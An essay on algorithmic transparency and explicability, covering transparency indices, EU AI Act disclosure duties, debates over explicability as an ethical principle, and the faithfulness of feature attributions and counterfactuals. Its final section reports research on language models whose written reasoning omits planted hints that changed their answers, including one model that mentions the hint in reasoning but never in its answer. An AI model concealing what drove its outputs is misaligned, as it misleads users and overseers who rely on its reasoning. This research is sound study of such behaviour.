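Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that transparency is often an inadequate way to hold algorithms to account. People who can see inside a system may not understand it, and even those who do may be unable to change it. If every bank in the country buys the same credit-scoring program, an applicant who fully understands its faults still has nowhere else to borrow. Disclosure can even protect powerful companies if they can answer every complaint by saying that they published the facts and customers were free to read them.

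The cases described earlier support both sides. Amsterdam's Participation Council had information about Smart Check but no veto, so the city could go ahead against its advice. The researchers who found racial bias in the hospital software had no power over its manufacturer either, but their evidence was hard to dispute and the manufacturer was willing to act on it.

Ananny and Crawford are right that transparency is not sufficient for accountability. It is still worth having, but somebody also needs the authority to act on what they see. An explanation given to a rejected applicant is worth more if a court or ombudsman can overturn the refusal, and an auditor's report is worth more if a regulator can suspend the program.

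Disclosure can also harm people directly. If a bank publishes default rates by village and has only one borrower in a village, everybody there can learn whether that person repaid. Fraudsters who know which transactions trigger an investigation can avoid them. The usual answer is to limit the audience. Hayes and colleagues would allow a company to withhold sensitive details from the public if it documents and justifies the restriction and a reliable auditor with sufficient enforcement powers can still see them. The public then has to trust the auditor, so Hayes and colleagues want auditors to disclose their own membership, rules and methods.

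### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Researchers have tried to measure transparency by counting disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of an index that began in 2023. It scored 13 companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chat assistants and similar products. Each company could earn one point on each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the company's main model, such as data, computing power and energy, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by 9.7 points on average.

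The average final score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, while Midjourney and xAI got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from questions the model was trained on.

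The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The latest score is not directly comparable with these, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the change as a decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, introduced 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. They also assessed a different set of companies. Still, seven of the nine companies that they scored in both years did worse, and some had withdrawn information. OpenAI, which had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024, named no supplier in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped stating how much data it had trained on. Transparency did decline in these respects, but it is unclear how much it declined overall.

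Companies often cite trade secrets or security as reasons for not disclosing information. Google argued that figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't justify withholding everything related to security. Eight companies, including Google, described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the point.

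The total score also depends on value judgments. Every indicator counts equally, so publishing a log of changes to a model earns as much as disclosing the overlap between training and test data. A company could disclose nothing about how it built its model and still score 66, the same as AI21 Labs, which placed third. Someone who cares mainly about copyright or energy use would want different weights.

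A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks some piece of information and naming whoever has it, which tells outsiders where to ask but doesn't give them the information. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the researchers compiled, partly because they included facts that no outsider could have found. A high score is not evidence that a model is safe or fair, because a company gets the point for disclosing a test of its model's risks even if the results are poor.

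Releasing a model for anyone to download doesn't guarantee a high score either. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all did so and scored below average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data required by a widely used definition of open source. Programmers can run and modify these models but can't check whose writing or photographs were used to train them.

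### What standards and the law require

The engineering association IEEE took a different approach in IEEE 7001, its 2021 standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. Instead of adding everything up, the standard sets separate levels, from 0 (none) to 5, for different audiences, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

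1. The user gets a manual that explains how the system behaves in typical situations.
2. The user also gets interactive training.
3. The system can explain on request what it has just done.
4. The system can answer questions about what it would do in another situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously, and adapts the explanation to the user.

A loan program that gave reasons on screen but kept no records could be rated level 3 for the bank's staff and level 0 for investigators. Reporting the two levels separately is more informative than averaging them. But someone still has to decide which level each audience needs, and the explanations a system gives may be inaccurate.

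The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between audiences. Article 13 concerns high-risk systems, which include most programs that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how this was measured, known risks, the arrangements for human oversight and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties until December 2027 for systems such as those used for credit scoring.

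Article 13 would help a bank that buys a scoring program, but it gives the refused applicant nothing directly. The applicant would have to rely on other provisions, including a separate right to an explanation. If the bank builds the program itself, it is both developer and deployer, and people outside the bank might never see the instructions.

Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, is aimed more at the public. *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (Daws, 2026) reports that it places duties on both developers and deployers. Developers must ensure that chatbots tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The May agreement gave developers until 2 December 2026 to add these marks to the output of generators that were already on the market. Organisations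 that publish deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) must label them, with lighter duties for art and satire.

These disclosures serve a narrow purpose. A customer who knows that a bank's adviser is a chatbot may decide to check its advice or ask for a human, but learns nothing about whether the advice is sound or whose interests it serves. The marks in generated images are mainly useful to platforms and fact-checkers with software that can read them. Article 50 also requires a label on generated text about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Readers may therefore never learn that a machine wrote an article, but they can hold someone responsible for its mistakes.

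## Is explicability a new ethical principle?

Laws such as the AI Act specify what companies must disclose, but they do not settle whether making AI systems understandable is a basic moral duty or a duty only when something else, such as safety, depends on it. In 2018 AI4People, a European project chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, took the first view and proposed explicability as an ethical principle alongside the principles of medical ethics. Critics have disputed this ever since. The answer affects whether a hospital may use an accurate program that nobody can explain.

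### How the fifth principle arose

By 2018 so many organisations had issued principles for AI that companies could choose the ones they liked. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent sets to find what they shared. These came from a conference at Asilomar in California, the University of Montreal, the engineering association IEEE, an ethics group advising the European Commission, a committee of Britain's House of Lords, and the Partnership on AI, which includes companies and civil society groups. Floridi and Cowls excluded five of Asilomar's 23 principles and five of the Partnership's eight, leaving 47 across the six sets.

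Most of the 47 fitted under the four principles of bioethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979.

| Principle | In medicine | In the AI documents |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Do good | Promote well-being and the common good, sustain the planet |
| Non-maleficence | Avoid harm | Protect privacy, prevent misuse and an arms race |
| Autonomy | Respect people's own decisions | Let humans choose which decisions to delegate, and take them back |
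| Justice | Distribute benefits and harms fairly | Eliminate discrimination, share prosperity |

The documents also included calls for "transparency", "accountability", "intelligibility" and systems that people can interpret. Floridi and Cowls grouped these under explicability, which combines intelligibility with accountability.

Intelligibility and accountability can exist without each other. A company might accept full legal responsibility for a program that nobody understands, while a hobbyist might publish a readable program and then disappear. Michele Loi and colleagues, who compared twenty codes of ethics in 2020, preferred three separate principles of control, transparency and accountability.

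Floridi and Cowls argue that explicability enables the other four principles. The medical ethicist Adams illustrates the need for it with a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk because they had died less often in its training data, but they had died less often because doctors had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would therefore send patients with asthma home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

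To know whether this model does more good than harm, someone has to find out what it has learned about asthma. Doctors deciding whether to delegate admissions to it need to know how it would act in their place. If a patient dies because of an error, justice requires someone to answer for it, which is difficult unless somebody understands why the error happened.

Comparing the documents can't by itself show that explicability is a basic principle. Privacy appears as a principle in five of the six sets, yet Floridi and Cowls put it under non-maleficence, as protection against one kind of harm. They could have divided transparency among the older principles in the same way. The case for a fifth principle therefore depends on the enabling argument.

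### What the Expert Group did with it

Floridi was also a member of the High-Level Expert Group, which based its 2019 guidelines on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group dropped beneficence as a separate principle, although the guidelines still mention maximising the benefits of AI. Explicability, originally introduced to support four other principles, was now listed alongside the remaining three.

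The group says explicability requires transparent processes, openness about a system's capabilities and purpose, and explanations of its decisions, "to the extent possible", for the people they affect. It argues that users' trust depends on this, and that nobody can properly contest a decision without such information. When nobody can explain why a model produced an output, the group says other measures may be necessary, such as records that let people trace what happened, access for auditors, and clear communication about what the system can do. The system as a whole must still respect fundamental rights. How much explicability a system needs depends on the setting and on how serious an error would be. A bad shopping recommendation, for example, matters much less than a bad parole decision.

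This fallback considerably weakens the demand. A hospital could achieve much of the accountability by keeping complete logs, admitting auditors and publishing error rates, even if its program were not intelligible and nobody could say why it had sent a particular patient home. The condition about fundamental rights is also harder to check in an opaque system, since explanations are partly meant to reveal hidden discrimination. Auditors can still compare outcomes between groups, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital software, but they have to think of the right groups to compare.

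### Whether the duty concerns AI or the decision

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects that a principle of explicability for AI wrongly applies to the system rather than to its particular actions. A parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. The hitting needs an explanation because it hurt someone. We don't conclude that children in general must be explicable, and Robbins thinks we should treat machines the same way.

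Many uses of machine learning would then need no explanation. Nobody is harmed if a program can't explain its moves in the board game Go. A bank's fraud detector may lock a customer's card by mistake, but the customer can confirm the payment and carry on. Robbins also describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. A rule that all AI must be explicable would forbid this program, even though it was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster.

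Some of these examples are less harmless than Robbins suggests. Robbins admits in a note that operators might come to ignore heart attacks that the program misses. Robbins also argues that a program that detects cancerous moles needn't explain its decisions, because a "malignant" label leads only to a biopsy. But a "benign" label can send a patient home with melanoma. Robbins could reply that this patient needed a more accurate program, and that dermatologists can't fully explain their own judgements of moles either. That is a reasonable defence of using the program, but it relies on how well the program has performed, not on its decisions being low-risk.

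Floridi and colleagues had recommended explanations for "socially significant decisions". Robbins answers that once people specify which decisions these are, the principle has nothing to do with AI. This is mostly right, but in practice a customer can question a loan officer after a refusal, whereas a bank has to think about explanations before it installs a program. So a duty to explain a decision also limits who or what may make it. Robbins accepts this consequence and concludes that banks should not use opaque machine learning for loans.

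Cheon offers a more flexible version, in which explicability is a prima facie duty that holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. The duty applies when a learning system assesses people in ways that affect their lives, so it does not cover a program that plays Go. A hospital could override it for a much more accurate diagnosis, but would need to give good reasons. Beauchamp and Childress's four principles can also be overridden, so a duty with exceptions can still be a principle.

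### The dilemma of the loan

Robbins's other argument is that explicable machine learning defeats its own purpose. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If a decision needs an explanation, a person must be able to check that the reasons behind it are acceptable.
2. To check this, the person must already know which reasons are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows this can write those reasons into an ordinary program, which is transparent from the start.
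4. Machine learning is therefore unnecessary for any decision that needs an explanation.

Suppose a program refuses a loan, with the explanation that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A bank employee can see that these are bad reasons. If the program approves another loan because the applicant has little debt relative to savings and a high income relative to rent, the employee can see that these are good reasons, but Robbins argues that the bank could then have programmed them in directly.

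The third step is the weakest, because the bank can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. The applicant in the previous section, who earned €2,000 and repaid €500 a month, scored 45 and needed 50. If the rule took off two points instead of three for every €100 of repayments, the applicant would score 50 and get the loan. Both versions use the same acceptable considerations. To choose between them, the bank needs to know how strongly repayments predict default, which it can learn from data.

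Robbins could answer that a bank can learn the weights from data and still publish a rule anyone can read. This reply saves part of the argument but limits it to models whose rule nobody can state.

Even for those models, the second step is too demanding. The employee can reject height as a reason without having a complete list of good reasons. An accurate explanation could therefore help the bank catch forbidden considerations while the model still finds useful patterns that nobody had thought of. The argument is still right that a bank should find out, before buying an opaque model, whether a readable rule with learned weights would do nearly as well.

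Robbins also thinks the explanation should go to the person who uses the program, because its purpose is to let that person accept or overrule the result. An applicant wouldn't know whether a given ratio of debt to income justifies a refusal. Cheon replies that decision-makers need explanations to stay in control, but the people they judge also need them to have good grounds for trust. Applicants can also catch mistakes that bank staff can't. The applicant who noticed that the bank had counted a paid-off car loan needed no expertise in lending.

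### Whether the old four are enough

If people are sometimes owed an explanation of an opaque system, the four older principles may already require it. In *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021) tested this idea in radiology, one of the first branches of medicine to use AI widely. They analysed seven statements that radiology associations had issued between 2018 and 2020. All seven gave the systems' opacity as a reason for wanting to understand them. Their other reasons included avoiding harm, being able to justify a diagnosis, and keeping patients' trust. The French radiologists took the strictest position, that doctors must not use an algorithm even for a second opinion if they can't explain its result to the patient.

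None of the statements used the five-principle framework. The European Society of Radiology instead adapted the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. This shows little about whether the framework is right, since the associations barely mentioned the four bioethics principles either. The more important part of the argument derives explicability from those principles. Ursin and colleagues reason that doctors must be able to check a program's results to avoid harm, and that patients can't give informed consent to treatment without understanding the diagnosis behind it. If a hospital denies a patient care, the patient has a claim, as a matter of justice, to know why.

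They also recognise that patients may want to understand their condition even when no treatment exists, so explanation isn't only a means to better health. They derive this from respect for autonomy, since a doctor who withholds an explanation fails to treat the patient as someone who can be given reasons. The same applies to the bank whose program never makes mistakes. If it wrongs an applicant by refusing to explain its decision, it does so by failing to respect them, and the principle of respect for persons is much older than AI.

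João Cortese and colleagues reached the same conclusion for AI in general in 2022 by asking what a principle is. In Beauchamp and Childress's ethics, principles are general norms that support more specific moral rules, and explainability depends on those principles for its support. Sometimes explainability is required for knowledge, because nobody can tell whether a system is harmful without understanding something about it. Sometimes it follows from applying an older principle to a particular case, as when informed consent requires a doctor to explain a diagnosis.

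The hardest case for this view is a conflict between accuracy and explanation. If an opaque program diagnoses a disease better than a readable one, beneficence favours the opaque program, and it seems that only a separate principle of explicability could weigh against it. Cortese and colleagues respond by asking what is bad about the opacity. If it might hide discrimination, beneficence conflicts with justice, and if it prevents informed consent, beneficence conflicts with autonomy. If it threatens none of the older principles, as may be true of a program that times traffic lights, they doubt that opacity is a reason to reject the program. They warn that people can easily misjudge whether a program is harmless. One that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue seems harmless, but it might make one group of patients wait longer than they should.

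This seems right about intelligibility but less complete about accountability. When a developer, a hospital and a doctor have each contributed to an error, justice may entitle the patient to an answer without determining which of them must give it. But the same gap exists when a scanner is faulty or a drug is contaminated. It is a reason to have rules about who is liable, but little evidence that AI has created a new ethical value.

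### Whether a principle can serve other principles

In 2023, Adams defended explicability as a fifth principle, accepting that it serves the other four but arguing that it can still be a principle. The critics assume that a principle must belong to the most general level of morality. But on one reading of Beauchamp and Childress's early work, their principles sat between abstract moral theories and a hospital's rules, and had authority because people with different theories could accept them. Adams argues that explicability is a principle in this sense, because any plausible moral theory will require professionals to understand the tools they are responsible for.

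There is also a precedent in the "mutuality principle" that Joseph DeMarco proposed adding to bioethics in 2005. Under it, people should look for ways to advance all the basic values together when two of them seem likely to conflict. It is about the other four principles and doesn't follow from any one of them. Adams thinks explicability is similarly about those four, because it sets the conditions under which people can apply them.

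This answers the objection that explicability can't be a principle because it is subordinate. It also makes the dispute partly about words, since Adams and Cortese's group both agree that explicability matters because of the other four principles. To show that explicability adds something of substance, Adams would need to identify a duty that the other four don't already imply. Adams says it would be reckless to use a tool you know you can't understand, but recklessness is already a way of failing to avoid harm.

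Adams also considers the problem that doctors would constantly violate explicability if it applied to all medical decisions. They often rely on hunches, and psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their actions frequently differ from the real causes. But applying the principle only to AI looks like a double standard.

Adams replies that outsiders can often explain doctors' decisions by looking at their training, their guidelines and the habits of their profession, even when the doctors themselves can't. The pneumonia case supports this. A doctor who sent asthma patients home in the belief that asthma protected them would be departing from what every colleague had learned, and somebody would probably object. The program's rule was not in any textbook. The reply is weaker for a dermatologist's verdict on a single mole, because training explains why the dermatologist looked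 at its colour and shape but not why this one seemed dangerous. Outsiders can also learn something about a program by studying where its data came from. Doctors and programs therefore differ in degree, although the difference may be large enough to justify a stricter standard for programs in cases like the pneumonia one.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine also provides an argument against demanding explanations at all. The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should matter more than explainability in medical AI, because doctors have always used treatments without knowing how they work. Aspirin had been on sale for about seventy years before researchers discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. If a trial shows that a drug is safe and effective, few patients would want their doctor to withhold it until its mechanism is known.

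Cheon agrees about pills, as long as doctors know when to use them and when not to. But Cheon thinks the comparison fails where people also expect a fair process. A prisoner who applies for parole wants the decision to rest on relevant facts about them, and a program's low error rate doesn't guarantee that.

The comparison also sets a demanding standard for medical programs. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and compare them with similar patients who don't get it. A prediction that fits past records is much weaker evidence. The pneumonia model was right that asthma patients had died less often, but this didn't show what would happen if a hospital acted on its predictions. A trial might have shown that, but some patients would have died as a result. Someone who could read the model's rule about asthma could have seen the danger beforehand.

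*Justifiability and AI* (2026) also argues that people can trust a model they can't explain if they can justify it. According to the paper, an explanation must give the reasons that actually led to a decision, which current methods can't do, while a justification only has to give good reasons for it.

This is plausible for moles, since a biopsy can confirm that the referral was right whatever the program responded to. It is less plausible for loans. Suppose a program refuses an applicant because of their neighbourhood, and the bank then discovers that the applicant's debts would have justified a refusal anyway. If good reasons found afterwards were enough, the applicant would have no complaint. Robbins gives the example of a chess player who makes the best possible move only because it leaves the pieces looking balanced. The move was justified, but that is no reason to trust the player's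 advice about the next one. Likewise, the bank's program will go on to refuse the applicant's neighbours, including those with no debts.

### In what sense it is new

The claim that explicability is new could mean that it is a new value, a new condition for applying old values, or a new emphasis. The arguments give little support to the idea that it is a new value. Refusing to give someone reasons when the reasons would change nothing is the best candidate for a wrong that only explicability could explain, but respect for autonomy already explains it.

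The case for explicability as a new condition is much stronger than the case for it as a new principle, and this is also the most natural reading of Floridi and Cowls's claim that explicability enables the other principles. Understanding has long been a condition of informed consent. But when people wrote the rules for admitting patients, a hospital could usually find someone who knew why a rule existed and could defend it. With a learned model there may be no such person, so the hospital has to make sure someone understands the model well enough before relying on it. The amount of understanding needed varies, because a good trial can sometimes take the place of an explanation.

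Explicability is a new emphasis. Anna Jobin and colleagues found in 2019 that 73 of 84 sets of AI guidelines included transparency or something like it. Ursin and colleagues reject explicability as a fifth principle but still see some use in the word, because it reminds doctors that giving patients information is not the same as helping them understand it.

Whether explicability is a value of its own or a condition for protecting other values matters to a clinic with a well-tested skin cancer app. If it were a value of its own, the clinic would have a reason to switch to a more explicable app that missed more melanomas, even if the change did nothing for patients' safety, consent or fair treatment. If it is a condition, the clinic should ask what it needs to know to protect those things. For moles that a laboratory can check, the app's error rates on different skin colours may be more useful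 than an account of how it works.

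## Do explanations show what a system actually did?

An inaccurate explanation can be worse than none. If doctors had received a reassuring but mistaken summary of the pneumonia model, they might have stopped looking for the danger to asthma patients. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes what the system computed. Engineers mainly try to produce one by building a model simple enough to read, calculating how much each input contributed to an output, or working out what would have changed the decision. Language models can also write out their own reasoning, although the text may not match the computation that produced the answer.

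### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. Such a model is its own explanation. To explain a black box, engineers usually fit a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, since nobody would need the original if the imitation matched it everywhere. If the two agree nine times in ten, one explanation in ten is wrong, and people who receive these explanations can't tell which ones are wrong.

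An imitation can also predict a program's outputs well for the wrong reasons. Most programs that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the American data, a second model could imitate such a program fairly well using race alone. The resulting explanation would be that a defendant is high-risk because they are black, even though the original program didn't use race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, because that comparison doesn't rely on any account of how COMPAS works.

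Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. Three rules learned from data, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter each of the 130 items wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one mistake. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more from being able to read its models, because this exposed errors in the data. Rudin sees no obvious way for a company to make money from three rules that anyone can apply, which may be one reason courts still buy COMPAS.

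This evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful characteristics, such as age or income. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where complex models perform far better, and nobody has written a chat assistant as a short list of rules. The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to imitations of a whole model, but a statement about one decision can be incomplete and still true. For example, the bank correctly told an applicant that they would have qualified with repayments of €333 or less, although it left out how the program treats income.

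### Dividing a score between characteristics

A feature attribution method assigns each characteristic a number that measures its contribution to an output. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from a joint effort among the participants. The software reveals an applicant's characteristics one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected score, and averages each characteristic's changes over every possible order.

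Suppose a bank's model uses income and postcode to score applicants, and gives one applicant 20 points when they needed 50. To find the expected score when one of these inputs is unknown, the software substitutes values from a reference population and averages the resulting scores. The table shows the results for two reference populations.

| What the software knows | Compared with all applicants | Compared with low-income applicants |
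|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 45 |
| Income only | 40 | 42 |
| Postcode only | 45 | 30 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

In the comparison with all applicants, if the software reveals income first, the score falls from 50 to 40, a change of −10. If it reveals income second, the score falls from 45 to 20, a change of −25. Income's contribution is the average of these changes, −17.5. For postcode, the changes are −5 and −20, which average −12.5. The two contributions add up to −30, the full change from 50 to 20.

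With more characteristics, the contribution of characteristic i is

φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of characteristics, S is any set of them that excludes i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the expected score when the software knows only the members of S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Twenty characteristics form more than a million sets, so the software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

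When the applicant is compared with low-income applicants, the changes for income are −3 and −10, an average of −6.5, and the changes for postcode are −15 and −22, an average of −18.5. The main reason for the refusal is now postcode instead of income, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. Both calculations are correct. The applicant's income is not unusual among people who also earn little, so postcode accounts for most of the difference.

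Choosing the reference population is therefore a techno-normative decision. An applicant who hears that income was the main reason might look for a better-paid job, while one who hears that it was postcode might suspect ethnic discrimination and complain to a regulator. An engineer who keeps the software's default reference may unknowingly decide which of these happens. The bank could at least state whom it compared the applicant with, or report both results.

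### When the methods disagree

Another attribution method, LIME, fits a simple model to the system's outputs for cases close to the applicant's. Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes when each characteristic changes slightly. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, 22 of whom almost always used several methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one of the 25 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

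Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven characteristics, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank the characteristics in opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a loan dataset with 20 characteristics. On images, the rankings from LIME and a version of the Shapley method had a correlation of 0.90, but those from two gradient methods that rank individual pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

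In a further study, they showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on and how they settle such conflicts in their own work. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they partly measure different things. A gradient shows how a small change in an input would affect an applicant's score, while a Shapley value shows how the score differs from that of a reference population. But a bank that can choose between several respectable methods can pick the one that gives the explanation it prefers, and people can deliberately build systems whose explanations mislead.

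One response is to train models so that different explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to let the builder control how much the methods disagree. But agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful if the builder has trained the model to produce it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses a computer-checked proof to show that correlated characteristics further limit explanations. Suppose income and postcode carry nearly the same information. One training run might produce a model that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on postcode. If the bank ranks the characteristics by importance, the ranking must either change when the bank retrains or be wrong about one of the models. The bank can avoid this by ranking the two characteristics as tied, but then it can't tell the applicant which mattered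 more.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Applicants often want to know whether earning more would help. Suppose a model uses income alone and gives an applicant 45 points, while the average in the reference population is 55. If contributions have to add up to the difference, income's contribution must be −10, whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score or lower it. A learned model's score can fall as income rises, especially where the model had few training examples, so an applicant who took the −10 as advice to earn a little more could end up with a lower score.

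Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem for methods that meet two conditions. The first is completeness, which means that the contributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference average. The second is linearity, which means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each characteristic, the method must give each characteristic the contribution it would get on its own. SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, a popular gradient method, both meet these conditions.

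The proof shows that if a class of models is moderately flexible, as neural networks are, then for any contribution the method might report and any way a model might behave near the applicant, some model in the class has both. Bilodeau and colleagues construct such a model by keeping its behaviour near the applicant fixed and changing its behaviour further away, where some of the reference population lies, until the method reports the chosen contribution. Income can therefore have the same contribution in two models even though more income helps the applicant in one and hurts them in the other.

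Suppose someone uses the contribution to guess whether more income raises the score. Let a be their lowest chance of guessing correctly across all the models in which it does, and b their lowest chance across all those in which it doesn't. The theorem states that

a + b ≤ 1.

A person who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so a person who uses the explanation is not guaranteed to do better than chance.

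This result describes the worst case, and real models might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a characteristic would raise the output, and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Methods that use only inputs similar to the applicant's sometimes did better on simple tables, but every method was close to random on images. The theorem doesn't cover a plain points system like the bank's earlier one. Most attribution methods work correctly on such a system, but people can understand it without them.

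Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, a bank that wants to know whether postcode affects an applicant's score can change only the postcode and see whether the score changes.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation reports the result of such a test, for example "with €3,000 more income you would have been accepted". In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) consider how these explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future. The bank can produce the explanation without understanding the model, and an auditor with access to the model can check it by running the altered application.

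Many counterfactuals are usually true at once. Under the points system described earlier, the refused applicant would have qualified with about €167 less in monthly repayments, with €500 more income, or with €200 more income and €100 less in repayments. Reducing repayments alone is the smallest change in euros, but the applicant may find it easier to work extra hours than to pay off a loan early. Somebody has to decide which changes count as small and which are realistic.

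What a bank should include when it explains a loan refusal depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the aim is to help people get a loan next time, the bank should leave out postcode, because few people will move house to get a loan. But if a different postcode would have changed the decision, that may be the most useful fact for someone who wants to contest it. A bank that reports only the changes an applicant can easily make could hide discrimination, even if everything it reports is true.

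A counterfactual describes how changing an input would change the model's decision, but an applicant may not be able to change that input without changing others. Someone who changes jobs to earn €500 more, for example, may lose points for having a new employer. The bank may also retrain the model before they apply again, so the explanation doesn't guarantee approval unless the bank commits to honouring it.

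### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Before they answer, many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language that anyone can read as an explanation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written steps. When it is unfaithful, something in the prompt affects the answer directly, and the steps look plausible without representing the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can test faithfulness by altering the steps and seeing whether the answer changes.

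They can also plant a hint in the question, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the influence of such a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version of this test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five text-based kinds of hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

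| What the hint claimed | Share of switched answers in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

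The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The models acknowledged using hints that involved breaking rules more often than they acknowledged deferring to an expert or to their own earlier answer. This is worrying for everyday use, because users often mention what an expert has told them and rarely supply stolen answers.

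Young also searched for telltale words such as "professor". They appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the final answers only 28.6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who saw only the final answer usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

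The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues (2025) had reported 39% for the same model and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the unclear cases raised it to 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which applied a stricter standard, gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. Deciding whether a passing mention of the hint is honest enough is partly a value judgement, and a company could improve its model's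 ranking by choosing the more lenient standard.

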